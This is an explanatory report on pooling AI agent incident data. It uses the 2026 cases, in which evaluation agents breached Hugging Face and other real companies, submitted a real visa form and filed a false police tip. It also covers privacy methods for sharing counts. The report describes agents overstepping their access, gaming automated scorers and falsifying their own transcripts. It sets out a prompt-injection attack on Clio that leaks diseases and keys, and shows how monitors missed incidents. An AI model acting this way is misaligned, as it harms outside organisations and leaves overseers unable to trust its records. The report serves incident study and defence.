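Agent failures are harder to count than crashes. Windows can detect that a program has crashed, but an agent that deletes the wrong database may receive a message confirming that the deletion succeeded. Crashes can also be labelled by where in the code they happened. An agent's decision to use a colleague's token has no such location, so someone has to judge what kind of failure it was.

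### Different tasks

The figure of 1 in 50,000 gives the risk of each task only if all 2 million tasks carry the same risk. If agents have permission to delete databases in only a tenth of them, all 40 deletions come from 200,000 tasks. The rate is then 1 in 5,000 for those tasks and zero for the rest, so the pooled average is a poor estimate for either group. Companies might also trust a better model with more databases. If the share of tasks with that permission doubled after an update, deletions would double even though the model was no more error-prone than before.

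OpenAI's data partly support this objection. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of the variation. Li and colleagues show how to correct for a sample with the wrong mix of tasks by giving more weight to under-represented tasks. The correction works only if the proportions are known, so a pool needs separate totals for different tasks and permissions.

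### Failures that come in clusters

Runs at the same company are rarely independent. Suppose one company in 100 has left a powerful token in a readable file, and the agent deletes databases only at those companies, once in every 500 tasks. The overall rate is still 1 in 50,000. An affected company would expect 20 deletions in 10,000 tasks and could easily notice the problem from its own logs. The other 99% of companies would see no deletions, however many tasks they ran, unless someone left a similar token in their files.

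In this case, the number of companies matters more than the number of tasks. A pool of 200 companies has a 13% chance of including no affected company. If all 200 had clean records, we could conclude from the rule of three only that fewer than about 1.5% of companies have the problem, despite the 2 million tasks.

Failures can also come in bursts, for example when an agent repeats a faulty command in a loop. One computer infected with malware sent Microsoft 27,000 error reports. If deletions came in groups of ten, the 40 would be four separate events. The chance of seeing 80 or more without any change in the model would then be about 5%, so the doubling would be much weaker evidence against the update. Counting affected companies as well as failures would reveal most such bursts.

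Hidden causes can make a clean record misleading too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step task in which one hidden factor decides whether both steps succeed. If that factor is present 1% of the time, each step succeeds 1% of the time when tested alone. Multiplying the two rates predicts that the agent will complete the task once in 10,000 tries, but the real rate is once in 100. If the task is an intrusion, someone who multiplied the separate results would badly underestimate the danger.

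Pooling logs is more useful when failures at different organisations can share a cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that faults in a widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, so one company's failure is a warning to the rest. Switching to another provider's model may not remove the risk. In experiments with AI agents in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. Whether this happens in other fields is unknown, and a deployer that uses only one model can't find out from its own logs.

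### Inconsistent labels

A pooled count is reliable only if companies label incidents consistently. If half the companies recorded deletions as "data loss" and the other half as "misuse of permissions", each category would contain about 20 cases and the problem would look half as large.

False alarms can make pooled counts hard to interpret. If monitoring software wrongly reported a deletion in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, a pool of 2 million tasks would contain 200 false reports alongside, say, 40 real ones. The total would rise from 240 to 280 if real deletions doubled or if false alarms increased by 20%. Someone would have to check a sample of the reports to tell which had happened.

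Microsoft had trouble with labels even though its computers generated them automatically. For a test version of PowerPoint, up to 37% of error reports may have been given the wrong label. The share of errors that reached Microsoft also rose, from an estimated 40–50% on Windows XP to 70–80% on Vista, partly because Vista let users agree once to send all future reports. If both systems had failed equally often, Vista would have appeared to produce roughly two-thirds more errors than XP.

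Checking labels by hand takes time, but reducing that work can require more sessions. Li and colleagues tested a method in which an AI judge labels the sessions and people check only some of the labels. It cut the number of hand-checked sessions from 3,045 to 896 but needed 8,943 sessions in total to reach the same level of confidence. A large pool could supply those sessions more easily than a small deployer could.

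These problems are good reasons to distrust a precise pooled rate, but weaker reasons to keep every figure local. A single deployer's records can also contain bursts, changing tasks and bad labels, and the deployer has fewer cases to help it notice them. If deletions doubled at many unrelated companies after the same update, the model provider should investigate even if nobody knew the exact rate.

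### The least data each question needs

Microsoft's practice of starting with a label and asking for more data only when necessary would suit agents too. The table lists the least data that could be enough to answer common questions about agent failures. In the table, a redacted summary is a short account of what the agent did, without names, code or credentials. Organisations need to define the counts in the same way, and any noise added for privacy would make small counts less precise.

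| Who asks | Question | Least data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Has this failure happened at more than one company? | A count from each company |
| Developer | Which known failure causes the most cases? | A count for each type of failure |
| Researcher | How often does it happen? | A count with a denominator, including from companies with no cases |
| Developer | Did the last update make it more common? | A count with a denominator for each model version and type of task |
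| Regulator | Does permission to delete data increase the risk? | A count with a denominator for tasks with and without that permission |
| Researcher | Do two companies mean the same thing by a label? | A redacted summary of a few cases from each |
| Regulator | Are several companies facing the same attack? | A redacted summary with the time and method of each attempt |
| Developer | Why did the agent delete this database? | The full log of that session, plus details of the tools and permissions |
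| Regulator | Did a company leave something important out of its report? | The full log of that incident |

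## What stored logs revealed about the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its stored agent logs and found three break-ins that it and at least two of the victims had missed. Discoveries like this are the strongest evidence for keeping full logs. They are weaker evidence for letting a model provider hold its customers' logs, because most of the incidents happened in developers' own tests, and the developers often had the relevant records for months before looking at them.

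### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach began in evaluations of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model, which accounted for most of the activity. They were supposed to work separately and without open internet access, but they left each other messages on a shared internal system, reached the internet and collected login credentials that other people had exposed there. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They did all this to try to complete their test tasks.

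OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble long before that.

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the shared messages, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation and found the makeshift message board, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
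- On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the shared system. They took it offline and preserved its storage. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know how significant the messages were, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.
- On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced its breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
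- On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate a different evaluation run. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an outside storage account.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI did not realise until that exchange that its evaluation was connected to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

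The June and July alerts all came from ordinary security and system monitoring, and none came from someone reading what the agents had written. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them. Storing more logs would not have helped in June, because responders already had the evidence and misjudged it.

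### What outside investigators could learn from full transcripts

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that include the models' raw reasoning.

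METR established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They aimed to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's logs could have shown what the agents took, but little about why they took it.

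The transcripts were not entirely reliable, though. The agents had researched ways to alter their own records because they wrongly expected the scorer to read those records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, some tool calls showed a different command from the one the agent had run. METR found only small-scale falsification, but even that is a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't tamper with them, as Zentera recommends.

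There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". The investigation used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, an amount few deployers could afford.

The investigation left some questions open. METR's data lacked a small part of the agents' communication, and METR could not explain why so many agents stopped early on July 12. The warning signs from May and OpenAI's handling of the incident were outside METR's scope, so it did not examine why staff let the tests continue. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says that, apart from these redactions, it left out nothing important to the conclusions without noting it in the report. METR admits that when drafting the report, it took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators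 in.

### Anthropic's search of its old tests

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all such evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

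In each case, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned around 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding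 that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and started contacting the three companies on July 27. The two it had reached by July 30 had not detected anything. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the package, but Anthropic still had to tell the PyPI team about the incident. Without the transcripts, these break-ins would probably have remained unexplained or unnoticed.

These are the clearest examples of incidents that emerged only because one company's disclosure led another to search its old logs. The same effort uncovered a fourth, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains in its later assessment that its first search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which contained the break-in, in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed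 to investigate.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is reassuring about break-ins of this kind, but Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search only because of an outside investigator's request.

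Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search involved unauthorised access, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six were attacks on the same company in the same exercise, so there were only three separate incidents, or about 1 in 47,000 runs. Both figures leave out the transcripts that Anthropic missed, and they are weak evidence about agents outside misconfigured hacking exercises.

### A second reading of the same transcripts

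In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation. It now blames recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

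Anthropic changed its view partly because it could re-run the models. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the stored transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. Stronger evidence that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5 until that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model, which had stopped on its own in July's account, continued attacking in most of the re-runs, so its good behaviour in the original log may have been luck.

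A redacted summary would not have been enough for these experiments, because restarting the model from a summary would give it different text. The experiments also required access to the exact model. A deployer with complete logs could try something similar through the provider's API while that version remained available, but it couldn't examine the model's internal activity as Anthropic did. To learn why the model behaved as it did, which is the hardest question about an incident, the deployer therefore has to share the log or persuade the provider to reproduce the problem.

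Even Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. Its examination of Mythos 5's internal activity only "weakly suggested" that the model's stated confidence was sometimes misleading. Anthropic had not yet studied the January incident in the same depth.

Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the three main incidents. The live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught them. The monitors that check stored transcripts by reading the model's reasoning missed the PyPI incident because, based on that reasoning, they classified the environment as simulated. Storing every transcript and reviewing them all with software therefore does not guarantee that a company will find its most worrying incident.

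### Forms submitted to real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, covers less dramatic cases in which agents exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

Hoefer describes a case in which a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a visa application. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It did this once in May and 19 times in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on October 8. The department had not processed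 any of them, and an official said its systems were never compromised.

The other case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic was using to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's page for unsolved murders and claimed to have seen someone who matched a description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the department's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

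Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not banned forms in general. A search of the logs for broken rules might therefore have missed the tip, and a search for hacking might miss a visa form that the agent simply filled in. The search of 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic described on September 9, had looked for signs of internet access and found nothing as severe as the four break-ins. Retained logs can be searched later, but someone has to know what kind of failure to look for.

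These two cases are closer than the break-ins to what could go wrong at an ordinary deployer. An agent that mistakes a live government form for a practice copy makes much the same error as one that deletes a live database instead of a test copy. The clinic-software company would soon notice that its database was gone, but if its agent sent something false to somebody else, the company might never notice, and the recipient might not either. Old logs are most valuable for finding these unnoticed failures, which a deployer also has the least reason to look for.

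Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the cases had minimal impact.

### When the test or the target belonged to someone else

The UK's AI Security Institute found another set of unsanctioned actions during its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, its standard practice at the time, and had tested the model without the safeguards Anthropic adds to generally available models. The institute published its report on August 4, and Anthropic published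 its assessment on October 23.

The institute counted all unsanctioned actions, which occurred in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. That is thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's first search, which counted only break-ins. The exercises and internet access also differed, so it would be a mistake to pool the runs.

Two other cases show that having the evidence does not guarantee a quick warning. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Fischer and Presta also report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google took nearly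 two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, though the three companies may have heard earlier.

Much less is public about what the agents did in these two cases than about the Hugging Face breach, so the cases are poor evidence of what logs can reveal. They are better evidence that a company with good records can still be slow to share what it knows. Australia waited a month, and keeping logs for longer would not have shortened that wait.

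In October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), they tried an SQL injection and impersonated Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. Nobody was harmed. Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November.

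The paired reports are useful because Trajectory knew what it had told the agents to do, while Epoch knew its own site and staff. Trajectory also disclosed a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, which no agent's log would have recorded. Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. He acknowledges that two reports are little evidence for a general rule, and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open.

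### How old the evidence was

The table shows long delays in the best-documented cases. For the Hugging Face breach, the detection date is the day OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

| Incident | Who discovered it | From event to detection | From detection to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI then linked it to its agents | 9 days from the start of the breach; about 8 weeks from the first sighting of forbidden internet access | Same day |
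| Anthropic's three July disclosures | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest | Three days, but longer for one company |
| January break-in | Anthropic | About seven months | By September 9 |
| Visa applications | Anthropic | Four to five months for the first; one to two months for the rest | Up to about two weeks |
| Police tip | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days |

If Anthropic had deleted its own test logs after 30 days, as it normally does with business customers' traffic, it would have lost the records of the January break-in, the earliest of the three July cases, the police tip and the first visa application before anyone looked at them. It would probably have lost the records of most of the August applications too. Anthropic keeps flagged sessions longer, but that would have helped only if automated systems had flagged these sessions at the time.

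Even the Hugging Face investigation lasted longer than 30 days. OpenAI gave METR a more complete set of transcripts in mid-August, more than a month after the attack. A company that routinely deletes logs therefore needs to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

These cases support keeping logs for many months, far longer than the 30 days that caused so much trouble with banks and law firms. A year of logs also exposes about twelve times as much to a thief or a court as a month of logs. A deployer can accept that risk for its own logs more easily than it can ask its customers to accept it at an outside company.

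### Whose logs they were

Anthropic searched old tests of agents it had run itself, so it was more like a deployer with good local logs than a provider reading its customers' sessions. A public announcement was enough to prompt the search, and OpenAI did not have to send Anthropic any transcripts. This suggests that deployers could keep their logs locally and still find old incidents, provided that they stored everything, heard about failures elsewhere and were willing to look.

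Test logs are also much easier to search than customers' logs. Anthropic's evaluations ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, so there were no patients' records or privileged letters to protect. A search across banks and hospitals could not be as simple. But few banks and hospitals could match Anthropic's staff, models and budget if they had to search their own logs, and APRA's findings suggest that many would not search at all.

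The agents in the break-ins were also unusual because they were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards that protect released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, but these tests are still a poor basis for estimating a hospital's risk. The visa applications and the police tip are more worrying for a hospital, because neither agent was instructed to hack anything.

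It is hard to say how many similar incidents remain in logs that nobody has searched. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. Anthropic is prominent among these cases, as it is in METR's catalogue, partly because it searched and published so much.

### What the victims could see

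Neither the agents' logs nor the victims' were enough in every case. Hugging Face detected its breach before OpenAI understood what its agents had done, but the companies that Anthropic notified had noticed nothing until then. The Philadelphia police had the false tip all along, but it was in a spam folder and nothing indicated that an AI agent had written it. A system that collected only agent logs would have missed the earliest warning about Hugging Face, and relying on victims alone would have missed most of Anthropic's cases.

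OpenAI and Hugging Face needed only two matching credentials, a server name and the name of a storage account to work out that they were probably investigating the same attack. Neither had to give the other its full logs.

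## Whether incident patterns can be pooled without pooling the logs

Suppose the 200 deployers in the earlier example, whose agents together delete about 40 databases a year, want to know that total and whether it doubled after a model update. None of them wants to hand over its logs or admit to a deletion. Existing techniques could give them a figure close to 40 without requiring either. They are much worse at finding failures that nobody has described yet, and a total doesn't show why an agent deleted a database.

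### Summaries in place of conversations

One approach is to have a model read the conversations and let people see only descriptions of large groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to do this.

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
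3. The software discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

This method's main strength is that nobody has to define the groups in advance. With agent logs, it might produce a group called "agent uses a credential it found after a permission error" before anyone thought to look for one. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic also used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. An analysis of 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

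Clio hides conversations from analysts and from anyone who reads the results, but its operator must hold the conversations. The 200 deployers would therefore have to send their logs to one company. If each deployer ran its own copy instead, the one or two deletions in its logs would fall below Clio's minimum group size. Anthropic left business customers out of the 2024 study.

Researchers outside Anthropic now have limited access to the system, renamed Anthropic Insights. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations but received only categories and totals. Because nobody could read the conversations, wrong categories were hard to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question forces the model to name a problem in every conversation,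 the results will overstate how often things go wrong. A question about agent failures would therefore need to allow the answer "nothing went wrong".

### How planted text can defeat the summaries

Clio's privacy depends largely on models following instructions, and an attacker can supply their own instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on a copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real chats from a public dataset. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease.

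1. The attacker writes a chat with the same age, gender and symptom, so that the software will group it with the target's.
2. The chat also contains instructions telling the summarising model to name the disease in the group's description.
3. The attacker submits 49 copies, one fewer than the minimum group size of 50. If the target's chat joins them, the group is large enough to appear in the results.
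4. The attacker reads the description.

The minimum group size is meant to protect the target, but in this attack it lets the attacker confirm that the target is in the group. When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack found the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a model guessing from the known facts. A more cautious version answered in only 17% of cases but was right every time. It succeeded for only 2% of targets when the dataset held 100,000 chats and the attacker knew five symptoms. Clio's final check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease.

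Annamalai and colleagues also planted instructions asking for the access keys in coding requests, and recovered 56% of the keys. The requests told the model to reproduce the keys exactly, which made the attack easier. The result is still worrying for agent logs, because they often contain working keys.

Anthropic accepts in its appendix that someone could plant conversations but considers this far too difficult for the reward. An attacker would not know the researcher's question or the dates of the sample, and the planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling and pass human review. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not rule out their attack and that publishing results gives people a reason to try it. Kairouz also helped design a rival system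 at Google.

The attack on a small copy shows that several layers of instructions to models do not guarantee privacy, though it does not show that Anthropic's published results leak anything. With agent logs, an attacker might not need an account, because text planted on a web page could enter the logs of every agent that read it.

### A limit that does not depend on the attacker

Removing small groups is not enough to protect them. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations where user frustration was "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%. Anyone can work out that the one missing conversation was "high". Similarly, someone can work out a company's contribution by comparing exact totals from before and after it joined the pool.

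Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Let M be the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. Two datasets x and x′ are adjacent if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every set E of possible results,

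Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, any result is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely with a company's record as without it. If a journalist thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular bank had a deletion, the published total could raise that to 23% at most, whatever the journalist knows about the other companies. A δ above zero allows a small chance that the guarantee fails.

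The guarantee's protection depends on what counts as one record. If a record is a single task, the guarantee hides whether that task ended in a deletion but may not hide that the company had twenty deletions. In a pool of companies, one record should therefore be everything a company contributes.

### The noise on 40 deletions

In central differential privacy, each deployer sends its count to a collector it trusts. Deployers with more than five deletions report five, so none can change the total by more than that. The collector sums the counts, adds noise and publishes the result. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the cap divided by ε, which is 5 here, and its standard deviation is √2 times that, or about 7. The published figure would usually be between 33 and 47.

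A doubling would still be noticeable. If 40 deletions a year is normal, the chance that luck and noise together produce a published figure of 80 or more is about 1 in 2,500, which is higher than it would be without noise.

The collector could publish the number of companies with at least one deletion far more accurately. Each company can change that number by only one, so the noise would be about 1.4, compared with an expected count of 36. The total number of tasks, which is needed to calculate a failure rate, would also stay accurate. With a cap of 20,000 tasks per company, the noise would be about 28,000, or 1.4% of the 2 million tasks. But publishing all three figures with ε = 1 for each gives a combined ε of 3.

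The cap also hides information. A company that had 20 deletions because of one badly stored token would report only five. This makes the pooled count of deletions too low, but it stops one company's problem from looking like a general trend.

In local differential privacy, each deployer adds noise to its count before sending it, so it does not have to trust a collector, but the total is much noisier. If all 200 deployers add noise with a standard deviation of 7, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √200 × 7, or about 100. If the true count were 40, the published figure could easily be −60 or 140, and a change from 40 to 80 would be undetectable. Matching the relative noise of a trusted collector with 200 deployers would take about 40,000 similar deployers.

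Randomising the answer for every task would be worse still. For each task, software would answer "Did the agent delete the wrong database?" truthfully about 73% of the time and falsely about 27%, which gives ε = 1 for that task. The collector knows how often the answers are false and can correct for it on average, but across 2 million tasks the corrected total would still have a standard deviation of about 1,360. The company as a whole would also have much weaker protection, because it would answer the question 10,000 times.

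### Adding counts that nobody can read

Secure aggregation lets a collector compute a total without seeing any company's count. In Prio, a version Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, each contributor splits its count between servers run by separate organisations.

1. A deployer with one deletion picks a random number, say 7,341. It sends 7,341 to server A and −7,340 to server B.
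2. The other 199 deployers do the same with their own random numbers.
3. The servers check that each pair of numbers adds up to an allowed value, such as 0 to 5, without revealing the value to each other.
4. Each server adds up everything it received and publishes its total. The two totals add up to 40.

Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so each share looks completely random. The servers' operators can read every count if they work together, but neither can if at least one follows the rules. The deployers might therefore choose an industry group to run one server and a consumer organisation to run the other.

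Engineers have been turning this idea into an internet standard since at least early 2021, according to *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (Geoghegan, 2024). *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) was still a draft in its version of October 21, 2026, although the working group had reached consensus on it.

Secure aggregation hides the individual counts, but the total can still reveal information about them. An attacker who controlled 199 of the 200 contributors could subtract their counts from the total and read the last one. The deployers therefore still need noise, but each can add just a small random amount, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. That is far too little to protect a single count on its own, but the servers reveal only the sum, in which the combined noise has a standard deviation of 7. *Toward provably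 private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) notes that such schemes can mirror the guarantee of a trusted collector.

Some deployers might leave out their noise, by mistake or to spy on the others. To protect privacy even if half of them did, each deployer would add noise of about 0.7. The total noise would then be 10 if everyone complied, and a rise from 40 to 80 would still be fairly easy to see.

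### Analysis inside protected hardware

Secure aggregation requires each deployer to turn its logs into numbers first. Google has a system that can start from the text itself. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected part of a computer that the computer's operator cannot inspect. Cheu and colleagues describe how data from a phone moves through the system.

1. The phone checks that a key service is running published code inside an enclave. It then encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it.
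2. The key service gives decryption keys only to those programs, which also run in enclaves.
3. A language model labels each upload separately.
4. Another program counts the labels, adds noise and releases only the totals.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports that Google uses the system to learn what people record with the Recorder app on its Pixel phones, such as reminders or business meetings. Developers can change the question they put to the model, because the noise protects the totals whatever the question is. For agent logs, this would be a big advantage over Prio, which can only add up answers to questions already built into the deployers' software.

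Lagzdin and Ramage give the guarantee as ε = 1 for each user, whereas Cheu and colleagues treat each upload as a separate record. If a deployer uploaded 10,000 sessions as separate records, the combined guarantee for the company could be as weak as ε = 10,000, which is no guarantee. Cheu and colleagues planned to let the system group uploads from the same source.

The deployer would have to trust the published code, the maker of the processor and the isolation of the enclave. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a set of slides on the system, Tandon acknowledges known attacks on current hardware. An operator might also learn something from an encrypted file's size or processing time. Strict local-only monitoring would rule the system out, because the log leaves the deployer's systems even if nobody can read it.

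The model that labels the logs is also a weakness. Tandon reports that Google's production system uses a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and processes up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. The pool's 2 million tasks would need at least 20 batches, and an agent's log can be much longer than a voice note. Labelling errors could also distort the count far more than the noise of 7, since one false alarm in every 10,000 tasks would add 200 false deletions to the 40 real ones.

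Google has since combined the two kinds of protection. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes secure aggregation that runs inside an enclave, so individual contributions stay encrypted even if the hardware fails. Each phone sends a single message, whereas earlier protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds. This advantage would matter less to companies with servers that are always online. The system adds up numbers but does not yet analyse text.

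The table compares the methods for the pool of 40 deletions, with ε = 1 and a cap of five per company unless stated.

| Method | What leaves the deployer | Whom the deployer has to trust | Noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of large groups | Full logs | The operator, and models that follow privacy instructions | None, but small groups disappear |
| Central differential privacy | Its exact count, up to five | The collector | 7 |
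| Local, one figure per company | A noisy count | Nobody else | 100 |
| Local, one answer per task (ε = 1 per task) | 10,000 partly false answers | Nobody else | 1,360 |
| Secure aggregation with shared noise | A count split into two random-looking numbers | At least one of the two servers, and enough other deployers to add noise | 7 to 10 |
| Enclave | Encrypted logs | The processor's maker, its hardware and the published code | 7 |

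### Rare failures disappear first

If a shared list of known failures includes "deleted the wrong database", the pool can publish a noisy count for it, however small. New kinds of failure are harder to report because the name of a category can identify a company. If only one bank's agent has ever sent a payment twice after a currency conversion, publishing that description identifies the bank.

Private systems therefore publish a new category only when enough contributors share it. Suppose each company can propose one category, and the chance of publishing a category that only one company has must be at most δ. With Laplace noise, the noisy count of companies must then reach about 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε. For ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the threshold is about 14 companies. A new failure at ten companies would almost always stay hidden, although someone who read the ten examples might well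 recognise the pattern. Clio has the same problem, because with the minimum group size of 50 used in the attack, a group containing only the 40 deletions would be dropped.

Much can disappear in practice, as it does in Urania, Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio. Software groups similar conversations, adds noise to the groups' centres and sizes, then drops the small groups. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The software adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model then writes each group's description from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation. Planted text can therefore change a few keywords, but cannot insert an access key into the description.

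Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chat data and compared its topics with those found by a version of Clio. With a combined ε of about 17, including the steps that build the keyword list, Urania found 72% of those topics. With a combined ε of about 5, it found only 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even that stricter setting is much looser than the ε of 1 in the deletion example. AI judges preferred Urania's summaries to the ordinary ones in 62–70% of comparisons, but this preference means little because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

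With Claude models, even Urania's weak privacy settings offered some protection against the medical attack. The cautious version of Annamalai and colleagues' attack was right 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. With Qwen models, it was still always right at ε = 50. Google has also used Urania on real data, in a study of image generation titled *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (November 2026).

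*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that tries to recover more detail. It starts with the questions analysts want to answer. It looks for categories in the data, and a model then suggests others that the noise may have hidden. The system publishes an artificial table with similar statistics, which analysts can use without going back to the conversations. On one public dataset, its accuracy on factual questions was 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method.

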